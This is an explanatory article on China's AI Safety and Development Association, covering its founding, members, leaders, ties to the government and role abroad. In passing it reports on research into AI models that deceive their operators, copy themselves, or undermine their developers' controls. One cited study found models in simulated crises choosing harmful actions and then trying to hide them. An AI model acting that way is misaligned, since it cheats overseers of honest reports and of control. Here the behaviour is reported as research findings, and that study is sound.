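# The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA)

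## What AI safety institutes are, and how China came to launch one

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a coalition of eight Chinese universities, laboratories and state-linked think tanks that work on artificial intelligence (AI). It debuted in Paris on 11 February 2025, where its members presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that studies and tries to reduce risks from AI, often by testing the most advanced models. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. China took part in the international summits on AI safety from the start but had no national institute for another fifteen months.

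### The British and American model

The first two AI safety institutes date from the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government said its institute would evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and academics. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, or tends to. The planned evaluations covered a model's ability to help with cybercrime or with biological and chemical weapons, harms to society such as biased outputs, the strength of the model's safeguards, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a system. To assess the risk of loss of control, testers would check whether a model could deceive its operators or copy itself without help.

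The government argued that it should do this itself because developers' in-house tests follow no common standard and outsiders cannot verify the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge that only a state holds. But the institute has no power to stop a release, and it does not certify any model as safe. The US Commerce Department likewise described its institute as "not a regulator". Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in NPR's *Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo says "Congress needs to act" on AI regulation* (2024) that fines or criminal penalties would need a law from Congress.

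Researchers usually add standard-setting to the list. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Elmgren and Guest (2024) sort the early institutes' work into technical research (centred on testing), standards, and cooperation at home and abroad. Not every later body does all of this. The EU AI Office, which represents Europe among the institutes, regulates and does almost no research, as Elmgren and Guest noted in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* in November 2024. Canada, France and India spread the work across existing organisations instead of creating a new one.

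The institutes also differ in resources. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper based on dozens of interviews, puts the British institute's budget at £50 million a year and its staff at over 100. Both founding institutes have since changed their names, to the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. The British institute still does the original mix of work. In May and June 2026 it published a test of whether models identify themselves as AI when users ask, released some of its evaluation software, and announced closer ties with Australia and Germany.

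### China outside the network

Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation to Bletchley, and China signed the summit's declaration. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm and resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" research network on the safety of such models. Britain's decision to invite China had been controversial, and some American officials reportedly opposed it.

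At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments declared that they aimed to link the new institutes. Chinese representatives attended the summit but did not sign the declaration. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings, but China was not a member.

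The best evidence for why China was absent is Raimondo's interview with NPR in the week of the Seoul summit. Asked about the absence, she said that Washington was beginning with "like-minded countries", which she had just described as countries that believe in democracy and oppose civil rights abuses. She added that the United States ultimately wanted as many participants as possible and had "work to do with China". So the United States chose its first partners on political grounds. It is not known whether Beijing ever asked to join or would have accepted an invitation.

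Everything beyond that is speculation, as most of the people offering it acknowledge. DigiChina, a Stanford University project, collected observers' private guesses: that Chinese bureaucracy had moved too slowly, that the organisers wanted China out, or that Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. Elmgren and Guest also suggested that Chinese bodies were competing over who would run an institute, and that a government that wants to lead in AI governance may not have liked copying an Anglo-American invention.

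DigiChina thought China was left out at least partly because it had no institute. That cannot fully explain its absence, because Kenya and Australia had no institute in November 2024 either, and both went to San Francisco as members. China had not signed in Seoul, but neither had Kenya, so that was not decisive either. These facts are better explained by the organisers choosing members on political grounds, though Beijing may also have been reluctant.

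Chinese observers saw it as exclusion. Before the San Francisco meeting, *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024), a preview from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), forecast that shared Western testing standards would deepen the divide between rival blocs and become a technical barrier for everyone else. A Paris summit attendee who writes the newsletter Geopolitechs reported that the Chinese delegation also saw the network as a way to settle the rules for testing models without China.

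### From scientists' warnings to a party resolution

In China, the idea of an institute grew out of a longer-running discussion among scientists. Singer and colleagues trace worries about catastrophic risk to a small group of Chinese experts in the late 2010s. In May 2023 several Chinese academics and industry leaders, including Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement came from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. That October prominent Chinese scientists joined Western colleagues in an open letter from Oxford calling for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. In March 2024 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory, co-hosted a dialogue on limits that AI development must not cross.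 *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) records that the computer scientists Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were among those who called for such limits there.

Public talk of a Chinese institute came a little later. At BAAI's annual conference in June 2024, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns on AI risk, joined a panel on AI safety, and several Chinese panellists responded to his comments with enthusiasm for a possible Chinese AISI. The following month, Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, publicly urged China to set one up and join the growing network.

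The Communist Party's leadership took up AI safety in the same month. Its Central Committee met from 15 to 18 July 2024 for the Third Plenum, which traditionally sets the direction of economic reform. The resulting resolution, *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024), contains some 300 reform measures. One of them, in the official English text, is to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".

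Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) translated the same goal as an "AI security supervision system". Neither translation is wrong, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security. It also forms part of the words for national security and cybersecurity. Chinese work on AI *anquan* often mixes concerns that English speakers keep apart. For example, BAAI's evaluation platform, FlagEval, has a category called "safety and values". Elmgren and Guest found that it covers help with cyberattacks, leaks of private information, and whether a model "maliciously slanders" the Communist Party.

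How much the plenum sentence committed anyone to is therefore debatable. It appears in a section on public security, near disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, which suggests that the drafters had large-scale dangers in mind. Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie researcher quoted in Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, called it the clearest sign yet that AI safety concerns had reached the top of the party. Official explanations were milder. The party's explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. In August, Zhuang Rongwen, head of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator and censor, spoke of standards for safety testing and emergency response, but the misuses Zhuang named were leaked personal data, fake information and stolen intellectual property, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. However, a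 senior official from Jiangsu Province called in the *People's Daily* for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable. The resolution did not mention an institute, but it gave the scientists a statement from the party leadership that they could cite.

### Rival candidates and existing bodies

Several groups had already begun to position themselves. On 19 June 2024 Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" and called it complementary to the institutes abroad. Elmgren and Guest doubted it was a real hub because the website existed only in English and its homepage merely linked to work the listed members had already done.

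China's two largest cities then set up their own bodies. Shanghai's information security testing centre and a research centre of the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab launched the Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory on 8 July, with support from municipal agencies. On 3 September, Beijing's city government set up the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, with Zeng as director. The institute shortened its English name to "Beijing-AISI", and in October it hosted a meeting with Britain's institute. Writing as its director, Zeng (2024) urged countries to prepare together for catastrophic or existential risks from advanced AI in *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation*.

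A name that would last also appeared in September, when a slide in Zeng's speech at the United Nations referred to a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as something like an AISI. The Internet Archive first captured a website with the matching Chinese name that month. DigiChina found no person or organisation identified on the site, and policy experts in Beijing were still saying in late October and early November that no official Chinese counterpart existed.

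Foreign institutes that wanted a Chinese partner thus had to work out for themselves whom to call. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, published that October, was meant to help them. Elmgren and Guest searched English-language reporting, Chinese search engines and Chinese government websites for bodies that did at least one of the three kinds of work and had close links to the state. They judged five to be the most promising:

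| Body | What it is | Research and testing | Standards | International cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank under the industry ministry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Lab | State-backed laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BAAI | State-backed laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical Committee 260 | Committee of the national standards body | – | Yes | – |
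| Institute for AI International Governance | Policy institute at Tsinghua University | – | – | Yes |

A "yes" in the table records activity but gives little indication of its depth. In February 2024, for example, Technical Committee 260 urged companies to attend to long-term risks such as deception and self-replication, but it specified no tests for them, and the first draft of the more authoritative national standard omitted the passage. The survey also passed over some powerful bodies. The Cyberspace Administration reviews generative AI services before public release and would probably be the agency to block a dangerous model, but Elmgren and Guest thought its censorship role made it a poor partner for democratic governments. They had similar reservations about Peng Cheng Lab, a research laboratory with close military ties.

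In their November article, Elmgren and Guest guessed that an official Chinese institute might combine such bodies into a consortium, which is roughly what happened. CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab, BAAI and Tsinghua all became members of CnAISDA. The standards committee did not join, and the new Beijing and Shanghai institutes were not on the member list.

### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA surfaced a few days before the AI Action Summit in Paris, through a sparse English-only website and an entry in the official list of side events. It hosted its side event on 11 February 2025, and two of its member bodies, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, organised it. Tsinghua's institute published its account the next day, as *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). This notice shows that CnAISDA already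 existed in February, although some later reports date its founding to June 2025, the month the Carnegie paper came out.

Xue Lan, the dean of the Tsinghua institute, chaired the event. Yao spoke about the speed of AI progress and the need for cooperation on its risks. Wei Liang, a vice president of CAICT, discussed Chinese standards and industry commitments. Other Chinese speakers covered legislation, the path to human-level AI, and uses of AI in farming, business and medicine. Tegmark, whose remarks had prompted the discussion in Beijing eight months earlier, argued that powerful systems should have to meet safety standards before release, as medicines do. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, said that a global network of safety institutes would be key to governing AI. The association also circulated a six-point initiative on international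 cooperation.

The organisers described CnAISDA as "China's equivalent" to an AISI, set up by major research institutions with the government's support to represent the Chinese side in dealings with institutes abroad. International exchange is the only one of the three usual AISI tasks that this description clearly includes. In its account, the Tsinghua institute describes pooling China's expertise in AI safety and development, but does not mention a testing programme for the association itself.

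The body's name was also unsettled. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" and is the same name that had appeared on Zeng's slide. Pairing development with *anquan* is standard official language: Xi Jinping regularly calls for a balance between the two, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI give them equal weight. The usual English name reverses the order and replaces "network" with "association". Singer and colleagues suggest that the English name puts safety first for foreign audiences while the Chinese one keeps development first for domestic readers, and that the organisers may have chosen "association" to avoid confusion with the International Network. This is plausible, but the organisers' usage is too inconsistent to confirm it. Their report has "Development and Safety" in the headline and "Safety and Development" in the last paragraph,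 and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, called the body a "Network" when she announced it in the *South China Morning Post*.

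## Members, leaders and the tie to the government

CnAISDA listed the same eight members in July 2026 as on its first website in February 2025. The table groups them as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) does. Some of the notes on what each member brings come from *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 AI Frontiers article by Singer, Elmgren and Guest.

| Member | Type | What it brings |
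|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University | The contact point, policy institutes and many of the leading experts |
| Peking University | University | Academic research; its part in the network is not public |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Research institute | Zeng Yi's work on AI ethics, governance and safety |
| BAAI | State-backed laboratory | Model evaluation, and a meeting place for Beijing's AI researchers |
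| Shanghai AI Lab | State-backed laboratory | Large models of its own and tools for testing models |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | State-backed laboratory | Research under Andrew Yao; co-organiser of the Paris launch |
| CAICT | Think tank under the industry ministry | Standards, safety tests and voluntary commitments for companies |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Research and service body under the industry ministry | Industrial research and support for trade associations |

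Shanghai AI Lab probably has the most to offer on testing. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of reports from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, the technology analyst Paul Triolo calls the lab perhaps China's most capable evaluator of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. The lab trains large models itself, so its engineers know how such systems work inside, which is hard for outside testers to learn. But it would also be judging its competitors. Triolo saw little public evidence that the lab could demand access to unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek.

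The member that most surprised Singer and colleagues was CCID. It provides research and technical services to the government and coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Another arm serves the military industry. CCID had taken part in some unofficial international talks on the digital economy, but it had a small role in AI policy abroad and did little work on AI specifically. Singer and colleagues guess that it might handle coordination and support, as it seems to do for trade associations, or that it might represent industrial development and so balance the members most concerned with safety. There is little public sign of the coordinating role, since CCID did not organise the Paris launch and the network's contact details belong to Tsinghua. The second guess is unconfirmed, though it fits the word "Development" in the network's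 name.

### Tsinghua as the hub

CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and so are many of the people who speak for it. In Paris, four of the six Chinese experts the organisers listed came from the university. At a closed-door workshop that CnAISDA held in Shanghai in July 2026, three of the four co-hosts were Tsinghua units, Yao gave the opening remarks, and Tsinghua professors gave two of the three keynotes, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Yao also leads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, so the coalition is less varied than its list of eight names suggests.

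Singer and colleagues attribute Tsinghua's position to its place in Chinese politics. Chinese academics often carry policy ideas to senior leaders, and university presidents are generally party officials. Tsinghua is the country's leading university for science and engineering. American educators influenced its founding, and it has had foreign partners ever since. All this made it a natural home for the network, but it is not known whether anyone formally gave it the lead.

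### The people and their views on risk

CnAISDA's website named ten experts in February 2025 but gave none of them a role, as DigiChina noted at the time. The term "leader" therefore comes from outsiders, who usually apply it to people who are featured on the website or speak at the network's events.

Yao is the best known. He is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and Xi Jinping has praised his work in a public letter. He is also one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western experts issue joint warnings. At the Shanghai conference in 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". In June 2025 he warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", according to *Promising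 Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American research group that warns of human extinction from AI. At the July 2026 workshop, he named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long periods, and "cognitive erosion", presumably a weakening of people's thinking.

Zeng Yi, who researches brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is at least as blunt about AI's risks. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that humanity had not yet given superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, a practical reason to protect humans. He also signed that year's open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. On a panel with US senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said there was still no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

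Xue Lan, who was on the same panel, complained that international agreements on AI were "fragmented". He is a public policy scholar who advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and he is mostly concerned with institutions. In 2021 the science ministry's advisory body, which he chaired, published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control at all times. He was also the lead drafter of a paper by several Chinese institutions that treated AI safety as a global public good. In 2024 he and Yao were among the many co-authors of a *Science* article that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control".

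Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has done the most to present CnAISDA to the outside world. Its website did not mention her when Singer and colleagues published their paper in June 2025, but by October they counted her among its leaders and called her its main public spokesperson. She leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. In a *South China Morning Post* article in February 2025, she urged the leading AI powers to work together on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. She also disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, who has warned against releasing increasingly powerful models for anyone to download. Fu granted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that openness makes faults easier to find. Her argument also suits China's AI industry, since many of the leading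 developers of open models are Chinese.

Yao, Xue and Fu all signed the Shanghai Consensus of July 2025, a statement from the fourth of the International Dialogues. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) contrasts it with the group's earlier statements, which described the dangers as largely in the future. The Shanghai Consensus said that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' controls.

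Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, treats safety more as an engineering problem. His "45-degree law", first presented in 2024, holds that safety should improve in proportion to capability, so that progress follows the diagonal on a graph of the two. In 2025 he added a five-level scale of AI systems, with safety standards for each. A system at level four, which would outperform 99% of human experts in many fields, should be able to reflect on itself as it develops.

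Xu Wei, deputy director of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, has done technical research on the same concerns. For a March 2025 paper, *Nuclear Deployed*, Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations in which 12 leading language models had to make decisions in crises such as wars and pandemics. Many of the models chose harmful actions without a malicious prompt and then tried to hide them. Models that reasoned better were often more dangerous. Because the crises were simulated, the results do not show how often a deployed system would behave this way.

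Less is known about the views of Wei Kai, who represents CAICT on the website. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, Wei is a vice-chair of the new AI safety working group in Technical Committee 260, the national standards committee, and Zhou chairs it. Both therefore have some influence on official standards independently of CnAISDA. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned in July 2025 that advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank, apparently CAICT, gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority, judging it unlikely in the near term.

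The scientists who give CnAISDA its reputation seem more worried about losing control of AI than the regulators and at least one of the association's ministry-linked members are. After the July 2026 conference, Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society reported that, according to contacts close to the regulators, "safety" still mainly meant security and control of information. Triolo, at the same event, thought this was beginning to change. The people who signed international warnings did so as individuals, so their signatures should not be read as the government's position.

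### Staff, budget and foreign comparisons

CnAISDA has announced no director, secretariat, dedicated staff or budget as of December 2026. DigiChina found no director on 6 February 2025 and could not tell whether there would be a secretariat. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research teams or budget, and suggested that the senior Tsinghua figures might form any future secretariat. They found much the same that October, and noted that the website still had no Chinese version. The network's description of itself in July 2026 names the eight members but no office-holders. CnAISDA has still held events in Paris and Shanghai, so its members presumably provide staff and money.

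Britain's institute, by contrast, is a government office with a large budget and its own staff. The gap between the two institutions is wide, but the two countries are closer in what they can do, because CnAISDA's members have their own researchers and testers. The network itself lacks people who answer to it and money it can direct.

Canada, France and India are closer comparisons because they also gave the work to existing organisations. The structure is therefore not unique to China and does not by itself show a lack of seriousness. CnAISDA does stand out for returning to the catastrophic risks that had motivated the first institutes. When France and India announced their bodies in January 2025, neither discussed whether advanced AI might be hard to control, according to Singer and colleagues. CnAISDA also differs in that its own members announced it, and an official confirmed the government's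 support only months later.

### What is known about government backing

At first, the only evidence of that support was statements by people involved. Fu wrote in February 2025 that CnAISDA had been "established with government support", and the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University said the same in its account of the launch. Chinese state media covered the launch extensively, which suggests official approval, but Concordia AI noted in early 2025 that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed CnAISDA.

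In July 2025, Huo Fupeng said that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Huo directs the Center for Innovation-Driven Development at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the agency that plans China's economy. He was speaking at a session on development and safety that CnAISDA organised at a conference in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI, this was the first time an official had publicly confirmed the government's support.

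Huo's statement added authority but little information, since its wording was almost the same as Fu's. Huo did not say which part of the government supported CnAISDA, or whether that support included money, a legal status or a mandate to test models. A month earlier, Singer and colleagues had suggested that the NDRC might be the sponsor. Having Huo make the statement fits that suggestion, but an official can confirm a policy that another agency approved. In October, Singer and colleagues still called CnAISDA's relationship with the government ambiguous.

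The members' ties to the state are much clearer. CAICT and CCID sit under the industry ministry, several of the laboratories have state backing, and the state supervises all eight. The experts also have their own access to the government. The foreign ministry, which represents China in international AI talks, depends heavily on outside experts, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities...*, a mid-2026 briefing. The briefing lists the Tsinghua institute that Xue leads, where Fu is honorary dean, among the ministry's sources of advice.

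The Asia Society found that no Chinese body had clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models, and that none of the experts around CnAISDA could formally negotiate for the state. Even if the NDRC sponsors CnAISDA, that would not establish such authority, since the NDRC's work on AI concerns data centres and industrial policy more than model safety. CnAISDA describes itself as "representing China" in exchanges with foreign institutes. On the public evidence, this means it can speak with the government's approval but cannot commit the government to anything.

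### Why a coalition?

Singer and colleagues argue that a coalition spared the government from "picking winners". Several institutions had overlapping claims to be China's AI safety institute, and a network could raise the standing of many of them while letting the party decide later who should do what. The rivalry of 2024 supports this argument. The coalition also looks like a compromise, since every member keeps its own functions and there is no director above them.

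The motive is an inference from the structure. No official has publicly given this reason, and the October 2025 article that repeats the explanation has the same three authors, so it is not independent support. The government, or whoever drew up the list, also chose to leave out the new municipal institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, though both have close links to member bodies, while Tsinghua did better than any other institution.

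Triolo's simpler explanation is that Beijing often governs strategic technologies, such as semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology, through overlapping institutions that combine research, industrial policy and standards. On this view a network was the default, and no dispute between candidates is needed to explain the choice. The examples of Canada, France and India suggest an even more ordinary reason, that using existing experts is quicker and cheaper than building a new agency.

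All three explanations may be partly right. Habit and convenience are enough to explain why China chose a network. Rivalry between institutions helps more to explain why the network still had no named head almost two years after its launch. A better test may come from the planned talks on AI between China and the United States. The Asia Society thinks they could push Beijing to concentrate model testing in a smaller group of CnAISDA's members with authority, and the government would then have to favor some institutions after all.

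## Speaking for China abroad

The six-point initiative that CnAISDA circulated at its Paris launch is its fullest public statement of what it wants from other countries. Singer and colleagues reproduce the text in English and Chinese. It invites safety institutes, international organisations, companies and individuals to work together on AI safety despite geopolitical tension, and makes these proposals:

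| Proposal | What it asks for | How concrete it is |
|---|---|---|
| Global framework | A central role for the United Nations, an active one for safety institutes, and the means to curb dangerous models | Assigns roles, but gives nobody the power to stop a model |
| Misuse | Joint action against disinformation and against terrorists, extremists and organised criminals who use AI | Names the offenders, but no measures |
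| Severe risks | Scientific agreement on risks and red lines, early warning thresholds, and more spending on safety research | No thresholds and no spending target |
| Transparency | Sharing of information on standards, regulation and research | Does not say what anyone must disclose |
| Technical safeguards | Research networks, expert panels to assess risks, and exchange of testing tools | Describes new bodies, but not who would run or fund them |
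| Capacity-building | Help for developing countries, including infrastructure and platforms for safety testing | Lists kinds of help, but no donors or sums |

None of the proposals has a deadline, a budget or a way to check whether anyone has acted on it. CnAISDA could hardly have promised much more because it cannot commit the Chinese government.

### The United Nations and early warnings

Under the proposed framework, governments would consult on AI governance mainly through the UN, while safety institutes would discuss common risks and share good practice. Beijing has long preferred the UN, where every country has a seat. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-led resolution on AI capacity-building, which more than 140 countries supported (Fu 2025, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*). The network of safety institutes was much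 smaller, and most of its members were American allies.

Singer and colleagues see CnAISDA as a sign that China is willing to discuss frontier AI outside the UN. The initiative partly supports this view, but it gives the institutes only technical work. A Chinese body could therefore join in that work without China accepting that a group led by the US and UK should write the rules. This may be part of the reason for limiting the institutes' role, although the initiative does not explain the limit.

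The most far-reaching line in the same proposal says the world should be able to curb the "proliferation and operation of dangerous models". Someone would have to decide which models are dangerous and then stop people from distributing or running them, and the UN has no such power over AI companies.

The initiative calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Such a threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which developers or governments have to act. One example could be the ability to give a novice real help with making a pathogen. To be useful, a threshold needs a test, a cut-off and someone with a duty to respond, and the initiative specifies none of these.

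The Chinese text is even weaker because it has no word for "thresholds". It calls for early warning about such systems, which could mean only that experts raise the alarm when they see something worrying. The difference may be due to loose translation. The English version also mentions "manipulation of public opinion", while the Chinese version mentions only making and spreading false information. But both versions openly mention existential risk, which is unusual for a body with government support. Shanghai AI Lab, a member of the association, later went further than the association by publishing its own warning indicators for severe risks in July 2025.

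### The dispute over open models

The day before the launch, Fu Ying spoke on a panel in Paris with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*. When asked why China had not set up an AI safety institute, she replied that a network let everyone take part and share information, according to *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (CISS, 2025).

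Their main disagreement was over open-source models. Most big American companies keep their models closed. Fu argued that this secrecy "makes people nervous", whereas openness gives people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems" (BBC, *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*). She also said open release fitted a Chinese belief in developing AI for people's benefit. Bengio answered that criminals can download an open model too, but conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in the Chinese model DeepSeek than in ChatGPT.

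Both can be right, because finding a fault in a model doesn't fix every copy of it. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can correct the model or cut off a dangerous user. Nobody can recall the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, and users can train away its safeguards. Openness therefore helps most with accidental faults, which users want fixed, and much less against people who want to do harm. Fu's case is strongest for models that could do little damage if misused, and it weakens as models become more capable.

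It also fits poorly with CnAISDA's own initiative, because open release is the hardest kind of spread to reverse if governments are to curb the spread of dangerous models. Fu's article about the panel does not address this.

Chinese officials have continued to favour openness. A vice minister praised it at the February 2026 summit in India, and the chair's statement from that July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai highlighted open-source development, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). But an action plan issued at the 2025 conference also called for safety guidelines for open-source communities, so its drafters evidently saw some risk.

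### Shanghai, New Delhi and Shanghai again

CnAISDA's first major public event after Paris was a three-hour plenary on development and safety at WAIC in July 2025. According to Concordia AI, it was the conference's first flagship session to focus explicitly on AI safety. The main forums in 2024 covered global governance, industry and science.

Wu Wei, Shanghai's executive vice mayor, opened the session, and Huo Fupeng of the national planning agency confirmed the government's support for CnAISDA. The foreign speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and David Patterson, all winners of the Turing Award. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and the heads of two member bodies, CAICT and CCID, also took part. CnAISDA released a revised set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies at the session.

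Concordia AI singled out a speech by CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, who called AI's rapid progress a "double-edged sword" and warned about its misuse for weapons. The warning mattered because CAICT is much closer to regulation than the university scientists who usually give such warnings. Western institutes had tested for this misuse since their first year, so the content of the warning was not new.

China was much quieter at the next global summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It sent a smaller delegation than it had to Paris, led by Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, and made fewer speeches and announcements. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the think tank IAPS, contrasts this with CnAISDA's highly visible launch a year earlier. It suggests that the Chinese New Year holiday, which fell in the same week, may be one reason for the quieter showing.

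Tsinghua still sent people. Liang Zheng, vice dean of Xue's institute (I-AIIG), was the Chinese expert in one of the summit's working groups. A junior colleague, Wang Jingyu, travelled with the delegation and attended a side event on the science of frontier AI safety, according to I-AIIG (2026). The institute's account does not mention CnAISDA, so the association's best-connected member seems to have taken part under its own name. CnAISDA also had less opportunity at the summit than in Paris, because the final declaration left out frontier AI.

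CnAISDA was active again at WAIC 2026. The closed-door workshop dominated by Tsinghua on the evening of 18 July dealt with frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure. Its only co-host from outside the university was the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, a state think tank. The Institute for AI International Governance counted more than 70 participants, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, as well as science officials from foreign embassies in China.

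The stated aim was to discuss how to assess the risks of frontier models, how countries might recognise each other's safety standards, and what role safety research institutions should have. Yao said that open methods, shared standards and reproducible tests would build trust. The subjects were more technical than those in Paris, and the foreign audience was broad. But the organisers announced no agreement or joint project, and did not say in their account whether anyone from a foreign safety institute attended.

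### Still outside the network

CnAISDA had not joined the international network of safety institutes by December 2026. In February 2025, DigiChina suggested that the new body might make membership possible, but expected opposition to China's participation to continue. It is not publicly known whether CnAISDA has ever applied.

In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the same ten members that met in San Francisco in 2024. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) shows that the list was unchanged when they met in Seoul in 2026.

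Around the time of the Seoul meeting, the network finished its first guidance on good practice for outside testers. It covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out everything a model can do. CnAISDA's guests in Shanghai discussed similar questions that summer. If China wants other countries to recognise its safety tests, it will probably need the agreement of the institutes already settling these methods without it.

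There is no public record of a joint test between CnAISDA and a foreign institute either. The closest example is Singapore's work with BAAI, a CnAISDA member, on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Britain's institute has also approached Chinese organisations. These contacts suggest that cooperation is possible, but they do not depend on CnAISDA.

### American obstacles

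BAAI is on the US Entity List, so American exporters need a licence to supply it with certain goods, software or technology. The listing does not forbid meetings or the exchange of published research. But a joint test might involve unpublished tools or technical details, so American participants would need legal advice before sharing anything. The US Commerce Department runs both the list and the American institute, which makes cooperation between the institute and BAAI seem even less likely.

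American policy has been a wider obstacle. In January 2025 President Donald Trump rescinded the previous administration's main order on AI, and the founding director of the US institute resigned soon afterwards. On the day of CnAISDA's launch event, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The network also lost some of the $11 million the United States had promised it, of which $3.8 million was to come through the foreign aid agency that the administration then largely dismantled.

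Singer and colleagues add that many American policymakers fear technical cooperation would improve Chinese systems with military uses, and that members of Congress have proposed restricting joint AI research with China. In New Delhi, the US delegation rejected global governance of AI outright. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models by training on their outputs. China called the accusation "groundless", according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

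There is distrust in China too. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that Chinese state media had accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Fu similarly complained in 2025 that American efforts to hold back Chinese technology were "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation".

All this largely explains why CnAISDA has no project with the American institute. It is a weaker explanation for Britain and Singapore, which have both dealt with Chinese organisations. CnAISDA's lack of testing staff probably matters more there, since a foreign institute that wants a technical partner can go directly to BAAI or Shanghai AI Lab.

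### WAICO and other channels

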